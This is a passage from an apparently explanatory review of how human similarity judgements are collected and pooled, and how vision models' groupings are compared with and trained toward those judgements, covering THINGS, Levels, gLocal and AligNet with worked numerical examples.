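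The 958,400 comparisons come from about 30,000 screens. On each screen, a worker saw one dish and a grid of twelve others, and picked the four that taste most similar to it. Each of the four then counts as more similar than each of the eight rejected dishes, so one screen yields 32 comparisons. This is efficient, but the 32 comparisons are not independent, and some may be uninformative. A worker who finds only two good matches still has to pick four, and the two extra picks produce 16 of the comparisons.

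Wilber and colleagues combined these comparisons with a computer's measure of how similar the dishes look. Their method adjusts the positions of the dishes to keep two penalties small at once:

total = λ × (penalty for contradicting people) + (1 − λ) × (penalty for separating similar-looking dishes).

They set λ so that the two had about equal influence. People's answers then decide where they exist, and appearance fills the gaps.

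They scored the result on comparisons they had held back, which avoids the problem with labels. Positions based only on people's answers got 33% of these comparisons wrong, against 50% for guessing. Adding appearance reduced the error to 28%. Appearance also helped more than comparing ingredient lists, which is a little surprising for a question about taste. The paper doesn't report whether comparisons from one screen could end up in both the training and held-back sets, which would have made the test easier. It also doesn't report how often two workers agree, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 28% error any method could remove.

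A worker can also sort a batch of images at once. In 2011 Gomes, Welinder, Krause and Perona proposed crowdclustering, a way to combine such sortings. Each worker divides a small batch into as many groups as seem right, and a statistical model estimates a shared set of categories together with each worker's own criteria. This allows for workers who sort consistently but by different criteria from other workers.

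### What the noise ceiling means

The largest collection of odd-one-out answers is part of THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 nameable objects, from animals to tools. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, report 4.70 million answers from 12,340 online workers. This was after discarding 15% of the answers, which came from workers who were too fast, too repetitive or gave inconsistent ages. Workers earned ten cents for every 20 questions and typically answered each in under three seconds. They were told to focus on the object, but not what should make one the odd one out.

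The 4.7 million answers cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, but they are enough for a good embedding. Hebart and colleagues used them to describe each object with 66 numbers, most of them easy to interpret (one reflects how closely the object relates to plants, for example). These numbers correctly predicted 64% of the held-out answers.

The embedding's score of 64% is close to the best possible, because people often disagree with each other about the same triplet. To measure their agreement, the researchers showed the same 1,000 triplets to many people. For each triplet they took the share of people who gave the most popular answer, then averaged these shares to get the noise ceiling. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives it as 67.22%, based on 25 answers per triplet, and Hebart and colleagues'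 own estimates run from 67.7% to 68.9%. A model that always gave the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen person about two thirds of the time, and no model that gives everyone the same answer can do better.

The estimate is slightly too high, as Hebart and colleagues acknowledge, because chance inflates the most popular answer's share of the votes in a small sample. If 25 people picked at random, the most popular answer would get about 43% of the votes rather than 33%.

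A ceiling of 67% can also come from two very different kinds of crowd. In the first, people split the same way on every triplet, with two thirds choosing one answer and a sixth choosing each of the others. In the second, everyone agrees on half the triplets and answers at random on the rest. Two people picked at random would agree half the time in the first crowd and two thirds of the time in the second. The real data probably contain some of both. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues give a cat, a dog and a candelabra as an obvious case, and a knife, a table and a candelabra as an ambiguous one. The second crowd is much better for building a tree, because its members share a structure and have no opinion on the rest.

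Repeated questions help to separate the two. When the same person saw a triplet again 16 to 20 questions later, the ceiling was 86%. Some people may have remembered their earlier answer, so this figure is an upper limit. Still, the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that much of the disagreement is between people whose own judgments are consistent. Some of it may come from the open instructions. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* avoided this source of disagreement by having separate groups judge 190 of the same objects by appearance, function or context.

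### Does a pooled tree describe anyone?

Suppose 60 of 100 people always sort coloured shapes by shape first, and the other 40 always sort by colour first. Shown a red circle, a blue circle and a red square, 60 pick the square as the odd one out and 40 pick the blue circle. Pooling their answers gives the shape-first tree, which fits the 60 exactly but is wrong for the other 40 from the first split. When people differ in more ways than this, the pooled answers may not fit any tree, as happened with the three simulated respondents.

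Something similar may be happening in real data. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyses judgements of which of two distorted images is closer to an original. When pooled, these answers can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The paper concludes that differences between people who are each self-consistent could be enough to explain the pattern, so researchers may not need a complicated theory of how hard each comparison is. The paper can't check this directly because the data don't record which answers came from the same person.

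Many studies remove disagreement between annotators before analysis. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares language models with human answers to anchored questions about words, with at least 17 answers per question. It drops the 16 questions that ended in a tie and takes the majority vote on the rest as "the human choice", so a vote of nine to eight counts as much as a unanimous one.

There can be very little agreement to pool. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, had 115 people decide which of two pairs was more similar, where the pairs consisted of words, images or both. For the 161 comparisons that exactly two people answered, they agreed 52.8% of the time, barely more than two coins would. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is

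κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which here comes to 0.056, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper treats much of this as real diversity of opinion. That is possible, but nobody answered the same question twice, so the data fit careless clicking just as well. The pairs were also random, and there may be no sensible answer to whether one unrelated pair is more alike than another.

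*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that people differ. It uses similarity ratings and judgements of features to estimate that at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of a common noun's meaning exist in the population. People are mostly unaware of this and assume that others share their version. Experts also differ, and *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites low agreement among specialists about what defines a concept in their own field.

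Any such count depends on which differences are counted. In *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026), people's drawings of a concept fall into a median of two visual forms. For pizza, these are a slice and a whole pizza, a difference that might matter to a classifier, but for fish they are a fish facing left and one facing right.

The most useful recent result for elicitation comes from *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026), which analysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 people to examine how their judgements differ. The simplest possibility is that everyone has the same dimensions in mind but weights them differently. For example, some people sort by shape and others by colour, though both groups notice both properties. A second possibility is that some people's judgements run in the opposite direction from everyone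 else's, and a third is that people have quirks about particular items that no shared dimension can capture.

Higashi built a model for each possibility and tested it on people whose answers were not used in training. Each model uses a small number of a person's answers to predict the rest. For odd-one-out questions about faces, 20 answers from a person raised prediction accuracy from 58.8% to 65.0%. The gain was almost as large for faces not used in training. Different weights were enough to explain most of the differences in how people judged faces, and allowing for reversals or quirks added little or nothing.

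For artworks, by contrast, about 28% of raters had the opposite preference from the majority between abstract and figurative works, though the share was much smaller when other people rated the same works. This disagreement is only weak evidence against a shared tree, because the raters judged how good the works were, not how similar. Someone who loves abstract art and someone who hates it can both separate the abstract works from the figurative ones, so their trees could be identical.

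If people's similarity judgements differ mainly in their weights, a researcher could tailor a tree to each person without asking everyone a full set of questions. Even with ideal questions and no errors, a single person's tree of the 1,854 THINGS objects could take about 20,000 answers, or some 16 hours at the workers' usual speed, and the average worker gave only 381. Reweighting a map built from everyone's answers with 20 answers from one person would take far fewer answers from that person. Higashi did not build trees, and six percentage points is a modest gain, so this is a promising idea but not yet a method. In the meantime, a pooled tree would be less misleading if each fork were labelled with the share of respondents whose answers support it, because a dendrogram otherwise shows a fork that 95% support the same way as one that 55% support.

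### Language models as respondents

A language model can answer thousands of similarity questions in the time a person needs for a few dozen. Whether it can replace human annotators depends on whether the researcher wants people's typical answer or the range of their answers.

Models have become good at giving the typical answer. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) uses AI to extend lists of properties that people attribute to things. The study compared the extended lists with the originals on 1,424 triplets, chosen because the two implied different answers and differed most. People's answers matched the extended lists 86.2% of the time, apparently because the AI had added properties that people know but hadn't thought to write down. Given how the triplets were chosen, the 86.2% shows which lists better match people's judgments, not how accurate the extended lists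 are in general.

This is a change from a few years ago. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured the relations among 30 concepts with three tasks. People's answers gave much the same structure each time, while the structure from the language models of that period depended on the task. The human result also gives some support for pooling people's answers, since it suggests that at least the average is stable.

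Matching the range of people's answers is a harder test for language models. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to simulate populations with language models, either by making their output more random or by telling the model to be a particular person, with an age, a home town and a job. The questions included anchored ones, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. None of the ten models tested, all small even for 2024, varied as much as people do. Models further trained on human or AI preferences, to make them helpful and polite, generally varied less than those without this training.

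Newer models seem to have kept some of this uniformity. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) gave language models different personas and asked them which stories were more alike. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among a single model's personas reached up to 0.73, compared with 0.33 among people on the same kind of question. Mixing the personas of all the models lowered this to 0.42. The gap between models and people is somewhat inflated, because each persona's answer was a majority vote over ten attempts, which removes random variation that the human answers still contain. The study used stories, but if the pattern carries over to images, a tree built from one model's personas would look far more settled than one built from the same number of people.

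## Comparing trained vision models with human groupings

Researchers can compare similarity scores from a trained vision model with people's answers to the same similarity questions. They can also check whether the model's errors involve confusing categories that people consider similar. The first method usually requires the model's representation of each image, while the second requires only the probability the model assigns to each class.

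### Two measures of agreement

Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which a model picks the same image as people do. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues find the model's pick by measuring the similarity of two images as the angle between the lists of numbers that represent them, so an image doesn't count as similar to everything just because its numbers are large. On THINGS, guessing scores 33% and the noise ceiling is about 67%. The measure is easy to apply to many models, and *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) computes it for 162.

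The other common measure compares whole tables of similarities. The researcher makes a table with a row and a column for every image and fills it with people's judgements, either from ratings or from asking people to arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together. A second table holds the similarities computed from the model. The researcher then ranks the pairs in each table from most to least similar and correlates the two rankings:

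ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) explains that this method doesn't require translating one system's numbers into the other's, because it uses only how each system relates the items to one another.

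Suppose people rank the six pairs among four images, from most to least similar, as spaniel–beagle, beagle–owl, spaniel–owl, owl–truck, beagle–truck and spaniel–truck. A model gives the same order but puts spaniel–truck second because the spaniel is sitting in a truck. This moves one pair four places and four pairs one place each, so the squared rank differences sum to 20 and Spearman's ρ is 0.43. The model picks the same odd one out as people in three of the four possible triplets, an accuracy of 75%. Scores on the two measures therefore can't be compared directly.

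Figures for how well people agree with each other need the same care. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), which collects similarity judgments on one named aspect at a time, reports the chance that two randomly chosen people give the same answer. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% over a triplet, that chance is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%. A model can beat this human figure just by picking the most popular image, because it would then agree with a random person 60% of the time. When only one answer is collected per question, even this comparison is impossible. Born and colleagues deal with that by pooling questions about the same classes, although the photographs differ.

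### A human tree beside a network's

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths made one of the first thorough comparisons in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017). They collected 120 photographs in each of six sets: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a varied set. Online workers rated how similar pairs from the same set were, from 0 to 10. Each of the 7,140 pairs in a set received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400 ratings across the six sets from over 1,200 people.

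They compared the ratings with four classifiers trained on ImageNet. The best, VGG, accounted for 58% of the variation in the ratings for animals but only 19% for furniture. They then clustered the animals twice, once using people's ratings and once using VGG's similarities. The dendrogram from people's ratings had distinct groups and an intuitive taxonomy, but VGG's had neither.

Peterson and colleagues suspected that the network had the right information but gave it the wrong emphasis. They therefore gave each number in the representation its own weight:

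s(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ.

Here fᵢₖ is the k-th number for image i, and wₖ is its weight. If every weight is 1, this is the usual sum of products. VGG has 4,096 numbers per image, enough to fit chance patterns in the data, so the researchers penalised large weights and tested the fitted weights on ratings not used to fit them. The table gives the share of variation in people's ratings that VGG accounted for and the reliability of those ratings.

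| Image set | Human reliability | Unweighted | Reweighted, new pairs | Reweighted, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Varied | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The reweighted similarities produced an animal dendrogram much like the human one. But the scores for new pairs overstate how well the method generalizes, because both images in a new pair also appeared in other pairs during fitting. With entirely new images, the score for furniture drops from 0.67 to 0.35. That is still well above 0.19, so the weights captured something general about how people see furniture, but less than the dendrogram might suggest.

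Weights fitted to one set were mostly useless on another. The animal weights accounted for 2% of the variation in the furniture ratings, and the weights from the varied set lowered the score for animals from 0.58 to 0.41. People may attend to different features when they compare chairs than when they compare monkeys, or 120 photographs may be too few to determine 4,096 weights.

Peterson and colleagues report that weights fitted to five sets at once worked well on the sixth, with scores of 0.53 to 0.63. These scores are questionable. Fruits score 0.63, higher than the 0.53 from weights fitted to fruits themselves, and animals, the easiest set in the table, have the lowest score. We would expect this pattern if each score described the five sets used in the fit rather than the one left out.

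A second experiment tested the groupings without ratings. Peterson and colleagues clustered new photographs into two, three or four groups, using either VGG's original similarities or the reweighted ones. In the experiment, 2,880 people learned the groups by guessing and being told whether they were right. People learned the groups based on reweighted similarities more easily. Only the original animal groups put primates with four-legged animals.

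### What makes a network agree with people

In their 2022 comparison, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well a network classifies images and how human-like its representations are. Across the networks they tested, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS was only 0.099. This suggests that ordinary progress in image classification won't be enough to align networks with human groupings.

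A reference test also used triplets built from the CIFAR-100 superclasses. On these triplets, the better classifiers did score higher, and the correlation was strong. A researcher who used only the superclasses would have concluded that networks were steadily approaching human categories. This is good evidence that a ready-made hierarchy can't always replace people's answers, even for everyday objects.

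A network's size and design made little difference to how well it matched human groupings, but its training objective and training data mattered a great deal. Networks of the same design got clearly different scores when trained with different losses. Among networks trained without labels, those that push the representations of different images apart matched people better than those that only pull altered copies of the same image together. Networks trained on images with captions, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, also tended to do better, most clearly after a fitted adjustment similar to Peterson's.

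After that adjustment, all the caption-trained networks scored between 60% and 61.5%, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. More data alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap. Agreement also depended on the subject. The networks represented animals and food well but did poorly on objects related to sports or royalty.

### Broad distinctions and class boundaries

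Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues built a dataset called Levels to find where in a hierarchy a model departs from people, which a single score doesn't show. They asked 473 people to pick the odd one out in triplets of ImageNet photographs. Each person answered 330 questions, and five people saw each triplet. Broad triplets show three different categories, boundary triplets two images of one class and one of another, and fine triplets three images of the same class. To stop dogs and birds from dominating, the researchers sampled evenly from 717 wider categories instead of from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

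The table gives each model's odd-one-out accuracy, in percent, before any fine-tuning on human judgements. The ViT networks learned from ImageNet labels, and the DINO networks learned from images alone. SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and CapPa learned to write captions. Gemini is Google's general-purpose model, which can answer the odd-one-out question in words.

| Model | Broad | Fine | Boundary |
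|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, small | 40.1 | 51.3 | 92.2 |
| ViT, medium | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| ViT, large | 35.5 | 40.8 | 93.7 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 49.4 | 70.4 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 | 53.4 | 82.0 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 90.1 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.0 | 58.8 | 89.2 |
| Human reliability | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

The large ViT agrees with people 94% of the time at class boundaries but is barely better than chance on broad triplets. The labels it was trained on determine the answer to every boundary triplet but contain no information about how different classes relate. All three ViTs were trained on the same labels, and the smallest agrees with people most often on broad triplets.

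The correlation measure shows a similar gap between networks. For 118 ImageNet photographs that 20 people arranged by similarity, the large ViT's correlation with their judgments was 0.04, while DINOv2's was 0.49.

These results don't quite support the claim that models capture fine relations much better than broad ones, because most of the networks also did poorly on fine triplets. Fine triplets also don't test relations among dog breeds, since all three photographs might show beagles, leaving people to choose by pose, colour or setting. No part of Levels systematically tests the middle of a tree, such as with two breeds of dog and a cat. Broad triplets include some like a dog, an owl and a truck, but random sampling from 717 categories must also produce many like a teapot, a trombone and a barn. People took longest over broad triplets, with a median of 3.25 seconds against 2.04 at class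 boundaries.

Fine-tuned models can score above the human figure in the last row because the two are measured differently. The human figure is the rate at which one person matches the majority of the other four, whereas a model's score is the rate at which it matches the majority of all five. Suppose 60% of people would choose one image and 20% would choose each of the other two. If ties are broken at random, a model that always picks the popular image would match the majority of five about 77% of the time, but one person would match the majority of the other four only 49% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.3% on broad triplets is close to the human figure, but it is therefore probably well short of the best possible score.

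Coarser labels might help if networks learn the boundaries between classes from labels but not how the classes relate to each other. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares a network trained on only eight broad classes with one trained on fine-grained classes. The coarse network agreed better with people's similarity judgements of the THINGS objects in every semantic category.

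Results from Levels offer some support for this, although the researchers interpret them differently. They tested four older network designs, each trained once on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and once on Ecoset, a collection of about the same size with 565 classes chosen to reflect human experience. They conclude that the Ecoset versions mostly agree less with people, probably because Ecoset has fewer classes. But in their results, three of the four designs did better on broad triplets after training on Ecoset, and across all three kinds of triplet, each collection gave the better result in six of the twelve comparisons. Ecoset did worse mainly at class boundaries, where having more classes should help.

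### Newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and the few results on 2026 models come from other tests. Li, Groos and Bent asked which of two pairs was more similar. On pairs of images, the models they tested agreed with people 58.5% to 63.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 100 such comparisons, the margin of error is about ten points either way, which is too wide to rank the models. The human annotators also barely agreed with each other, so the models had little consensus to match.

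*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) has the advantage of using a task with right answers. It tests 45 models on perceptual grouping, the way people see separate elements as belonging together, and checks whether the models fail on the same items as people. It again measures agreement with κ, here applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. Suppose a person and a model are each right 80% of the time. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of items. If the actual figure is 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

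Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those 34 matched people's mistakes as closely as people match each other's. Claude Opus 4.6 led those four. A high score on one kind of similarity also did little to predict a model's score on another. DINOv2 was the best image network at grouping by colour but only average at odd-one-out questions about meaning, where CLIP, which was trained on captions, was best.

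Networks that agree with people on broad categories may also have features that are easier for people to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people understand the visual features that six networks use. In one task, participants saw nine photographs marked to show where a feature responds, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph. People predicted the features better when a network's similarities more closely matched human answers on THINGS (a correlation of 0.84). Agreement on fine distinctions made no clear difference.

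Six networks is a very small sample, and the correlation with the broad triplets of Levels was not statistically significant. The results also conflict with the table above, where four of the networks appear, at least by name. Their order for understandable features is the exact reverse of their order on broad triplets in the table, with the medium ViT first in one and last in the other. This could be because Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained their own ViTs, while Colin and colleagues used ready-made ones. If so, a published score for "ViT" may not hold for a separately trained model of the same design.

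### Following a classifier's uncertainty up a tree

The other way to check a model is to study what it confuses. Bertinetto and colleagues' grading of mistakes uses only the classifier's top answer. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, use the probabilities of all the classes. They place each probability at the matching class in a hierarchy and give every broader group the sum of the probabilities below it. They then measure the classifier's uncertainty at each level by its entropy,

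H = −Σ v log₂ v,

where v runs over the values at that level. Entropy is 0 bits when one class or group has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. The fall in entropy from one level to the next, averaged over many images, is what Boggust and colleagues call the abstraction match. A large fall means that the classifier mostly hesitates between things that the hierarchy puts together.

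Suppose a classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.4 for apple, 0.3 for pear and 0.3 for motorcycle. The entropy over these classes is 1.57 bits. One level up the hierarchy, fruit has a probability of 0.7 and vehicle 0.3, and the entropy is 0.88 bits. Moving up a level removes 0.69 bits, or 44% of the uncertainty, and the rest is uncertainty between fruit and vehicle. If the third class were grape instead of motorcycle, the entropy at the higher level would be zero.

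A result for one image can mislead, because merging any classes removes some uncertainty. A nonsensical tree that grouped apples with motorcycles and left pears alone would also give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and so the same 0.88 bits of uncertainty. This matters less with many classes. If someone shuffled CIFAR-100's classes among its 20 superclasses, any two classes would share a superclass only 4% of the time, so merging classes by the shuffled tree would rarely remove a classifier's uncertainty between two classes.

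Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a small classifier that was trained on CIFAR-100 and labeled 67.7% of test images correctly. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, moving up the hierarchy from these labels to "people" removed 74% of the classifier's uncertainty, far more than a shuffled hierarchy could. The classifier had also learned to group trees together.

Most of the classifier's mistakes were more serious. In nearly half of cases, it was confident in one class or one superclass, but these cases included only 18% of its mistakes. In almost a quarter of cases, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated groups, and these included half of its mistakes. For one picture, it split its probability between classes as different as elephants and mushrooms, perhaps because both are grey.

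The method reveals little when a classifier is confident, whether right or wrong, because there is almost no uncertainty to examine. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge this for confident correct answers and suggest looking inside the network instead. Odd-one-out tests of the network's representation already do that, and they don't depend on how confident the classifier is.

Adding probabilities up a concept hierarchy could also improve a classifier's answers. One of the language-model researchers who tried the method suggested giving the most specific answer that passes a chosen level of confidence. A classifier that splits its probability between oak, maple and willow could then answer "tree".

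### When the hierarchy is at fault

A mismatch between a classifier and a hierarchy doesn't show which of them should change. For one picture, the CIFAR-100 classifier split its prediction among shark, whale and dolphin, which counts as a mismatch because the dataset puts sharks in a different superclass from the other two. But in a picture 32 pixels wide, sharks and whales differ in little except their outlines, and many people might group them too. The classifier's confusions also fitted badly with "vehicles 2", but that group exists because every superclass must have exactly five members.

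Boggust and colleagues found similar problems in medicine by checking the labels in a dataset instead of a model. The dataset, MIMIC-III, contains hospital records in which staff have labelled each patient's stay with codes for diseases and procedures. The codes belong to ICD-9, a World Health Organization hierarchy with 21,116 entries on seven levels. Two professional medical coders and two managers responsible for the codes at national health organisations explored how 3,372 records were distributed over this hierarchy.

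The experts noticed that heart disease and diabetes were common in the records, while codes for pregnancy and childbirth were rare. A model trained on these records might therefore do badly in a maternity clinic. It also worried them that hospital staff had so often used catch-all codes such as "other and unspecified anemias", since coders are supposed to be as specific as possible.

The hierarchy is partly responsible for that, because it offers an unspecified code alongside the specific ones. The World Health Organization made the codes more specific in the next edition, ICD-10, so the experts had found a known fault in the human categories as well as in the data. But the study was exploratory, with four people in interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, and did not compare this method with other ways of auditing a dataset. It shows that specialists can find real problems this way, but not that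 they find more problems or find them faster than with other methods.

### Using an elicited tree

The image and medical studies both relied on published hierarchies. Boggust and colleagues call this a limitation because such hierarchies exist only in some fields and represent an official view that individuals, such as doctors, may not share. They suggest that people could specify their own hierarchies interactively.

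Peterson and colleagues built a dendrogram of animals from people's judgements and compared it with the network's by eye. Levels also uses people's answers, but scores models against them one triplet at a time, without building a tree.

Combining an elicited tree with abstraction alignment would take little work, because the method needs only a hierarchy with the classifier's classes at the bottom. A person who made no mistakes could supply a binary tree for CIFAR-100's 100 classes by answering at most 665 well-chosen odd-one-out questions, which would take about half an hour at the speed of the THINGS workers. Real people make mistakes, so some questions would need to be repeated. The researcher would also have to decide where to cut the tree into levels, since a binary tree doesn't come with a layer of superclasses.

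The result would depend on whose concept hierarchy was used. A classifier that gave similar probabilities to "shark" and "whale" would score higher against a hierarchy that grouped the two together than against one that separated them, as a marine biologist's probably would. The hierarchy should therefore come from the people who will rely on the classifier.

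## Training vision models on human groupings

Researchers have tried to make models group images more as people do by training them on broader labels, odd-one-out answers and brain scans. Most of these experiments brought the models closer to human judgements, and many also improved performance on ordinary vision tasks. It is less clear how much of the improvement depends on human data, because the training procedures also introduce groupings that don't come from that data.

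### Labels at two levels

The simplest way to teach a network about broader categories is to label each image twice. Children hear the same animal called both "dog" and "Dalmatian", and Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, tested whether networks benefit from something similar. They used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as narrow labels, and 308 basic-level labels that other researchers had drawn up to cover the same classes. One network learned only the narrow labels and another only the basic ones. Two more networks started with one set and then trained on both, with equal weight:

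loss = 0.5 × loss(basic label) + 0.5 × loss(narrow label).

The narrow labels produced a dendrogram with no clear structure, while the basic labels produced one with three main branches, for dogs, other natural things and artificial things, even though none of the 308 labels marks anything as natural or artificial. The basic labels also affected how the networks extended a new word. People who see one Dalmatian called a "dax" tend to apply the word to other dogs. The network trained only on narrow labels showed little of this tendency, and the other three showed more.

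The basic-label network accounted for 57% of the variation in people's similarity ratings of 120 images, compared with 38% for the narrow-label network. But Peterson, Soulos and colleagues note that an older network trained only on narrow labels had done about as well as their basic-label one. The basic labels may therefore have made up for a weakness in the newer network's design.

Dendrograms alone are not enough to judge a network, because networks with similar clusters can differ in how well they account for the ratings. The two networks that learned both sets of labels had clusters much like those of the basic-label network, but the one that learned basic labels second accounted for 57% of the variation in the ratings, while the one that learned narrow labels second accounted for only 41%.

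Labels can be much coarser than this. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, eight broad classes worked better than 1,000 narrow ones. The eight classes come from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or not, and indoor or outdoor. Someone had to choose these distinctions but didn't have to compare any images, so at least part of a label-trained network's disagreement with people can be fixed without asking odd-one-out questions.

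### Changing broad groups without scrambling neighbours

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, adjusted models that were already trained. They left the network itself alone and replaced each representation x with Wx + b, where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants. They fitted both to the THINGS answers. For images a, b and c, the model's probability that a and b are the closest pair is

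p(a, b) = exp(s(a, b)) / [exp(s(a, b)) + exp(s(a, c)) + exp(s(b, c))],

where s is the similarity of two adjusted representations. Suppose the similarities are 2 for spaniel and beagle, 1 for spaniel and owl, and 0 for beagle and owl. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the pair that the person put together, so it is 0.41 if the person paired the dogs.

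When the researchers fitted this loss with only a penalty on large weights, the odd-one-out accuracy of a large version of CLIP rose from 46.7% to 60.1%. But the model became much worse at other tasks. Its average accuracy on new classes, learned from five examples each, fell from 67.7% to 47.6%, and only 12% of ImageNet images kept the same nearest neighbour. This makes sense because THINGS has one picture per object and its triplets mostly compare unrelated things, so fitting them does nothing to keep two photographs of terriers close together.

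The 2023 method, gLocal (for "global" and "local"), adds protection for these neighbourhoods:

total = (1 − α) × loss(human answers) + α × loss(neighbours) + λ‖W − cI‖².

To calculate the neighbour loss, the program converts each ImageNet image's similarities to all the others into probabilities, before and after the adjustment, and penalises the difference. Close neighbours get most of the probability, so the loss mainly protects them. In the last term, I is the table that leaves a representation unchanged, and c is the average of the diagonal entries of W. This term penalises any change other than scaling all the representations equally. The numbers α and λ set how much each kind of protection counts.

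With both protections, 76% of images kept their nearest neighbour, and odd-one-out accuracy was still 60.1%. Five-example accuracy rose to 69.9%, slightly above the original model's. Most of the protection came from the last term, since 74% of images kept their nearest neighbour when it was used without the neighbour loss.

The largest improvements came on tasks that depend on broad groups. In one, the model was given three of the five classes in a CIFAR-100 superclass and had to recognise that the other two also belonged. Its score rose from 73.7 to 87.1 out of 100. As a control, the researchers fitted the adjustment to deliberately wrong answers. This either changed nothing or made performance worse, so the content of the human answers mattered.

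Networks trained only on ImageNet labels gained much less, improving on two tests with broad categories but hardly at all on the others. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues suspect that these networks lack the concepts people use, in which case rearranging their representations could not add those concepts.

### A teacher that imitates people

To change a network more deeply, researchers have to train its internal weights. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained the weights directly on the THINGS answers, but in almost every setting they tried, the network became worse at learning ImageNet classes from one example. Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful models quickly overfit to so few images and forget much of what they could do.

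Their solution, called AligNet, first trains a teacher to imitate people and then has the teacher answer questions about many more images. The teacher is a large SigLIP model with a linear adjustment like the one in the 2023 method. The model itself stays frozen, and only W and b change. The loss is

loss = average of Σ p log(p / q) + λ‖W − cI‖².

The sum runs over the three pairs in a triplet. Here p is the estimated probability that a person would choose a pair as the closest, and q is the teacher's probability of the same choice. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The last term again limits how far the adjustment departs from a uniform stretch.

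Suppose people would split 60%, 30% and 10% over the three pairs, and the teacher gives 80%, 10% and 10%. The loss (KL divergence) is 0.16, and training moves the teacher back towards 60%. If the loss instead used only one person's choice, and that person chose the most popular pair, the loss would fall as the teacher moved from 80% towards 100%. Training on probabilities therefore teaches the model which questions people find ambiguous.

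These probabilities are estimates, because THINGS has only one person's answer for nearly every triplet. The researchers obtained them from VICE, a statistical model that gives each object a range of plausible positions. They drew 50 sets of positions from these ranges and averaged the predictions. The averages don't show whether everyone hesitates over a triplet or two groups confidently disagree about it.

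The adjustment raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. On a scale where guessing is 0% and the noise ceiling is 100%, that is a rise from about 33% to 85%.

### Ten million answers from the teacher

The researchers then used the teacher to compute representations of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images and grouped the images into clusters with K-means. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher assigned a probability to every pair in each triplet.

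Finally, they fine-tuned other models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities:

loss = average of Σ p′ log(p′ / q′) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here p′ is the teacher's probability for a pair and q′ is the student's. The student's weights are θ, and their values before fine-tuning are θ₀. The last term penalizes large changes to the weights, to help preserve what the student had already learned. The program divides the student's similarities by 100 before turning them into probabilities. Without this step, similarities of 300, 200 and 100 would give the closest pair nearly all of the probability. Dividing them by 100 gives 3, 2 and 1, which become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

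The students never train on a human answer. People's 4.7 million answers affect them only through the teacher's adjustment, which also shapes the clusters.

### How much closer the students came to people

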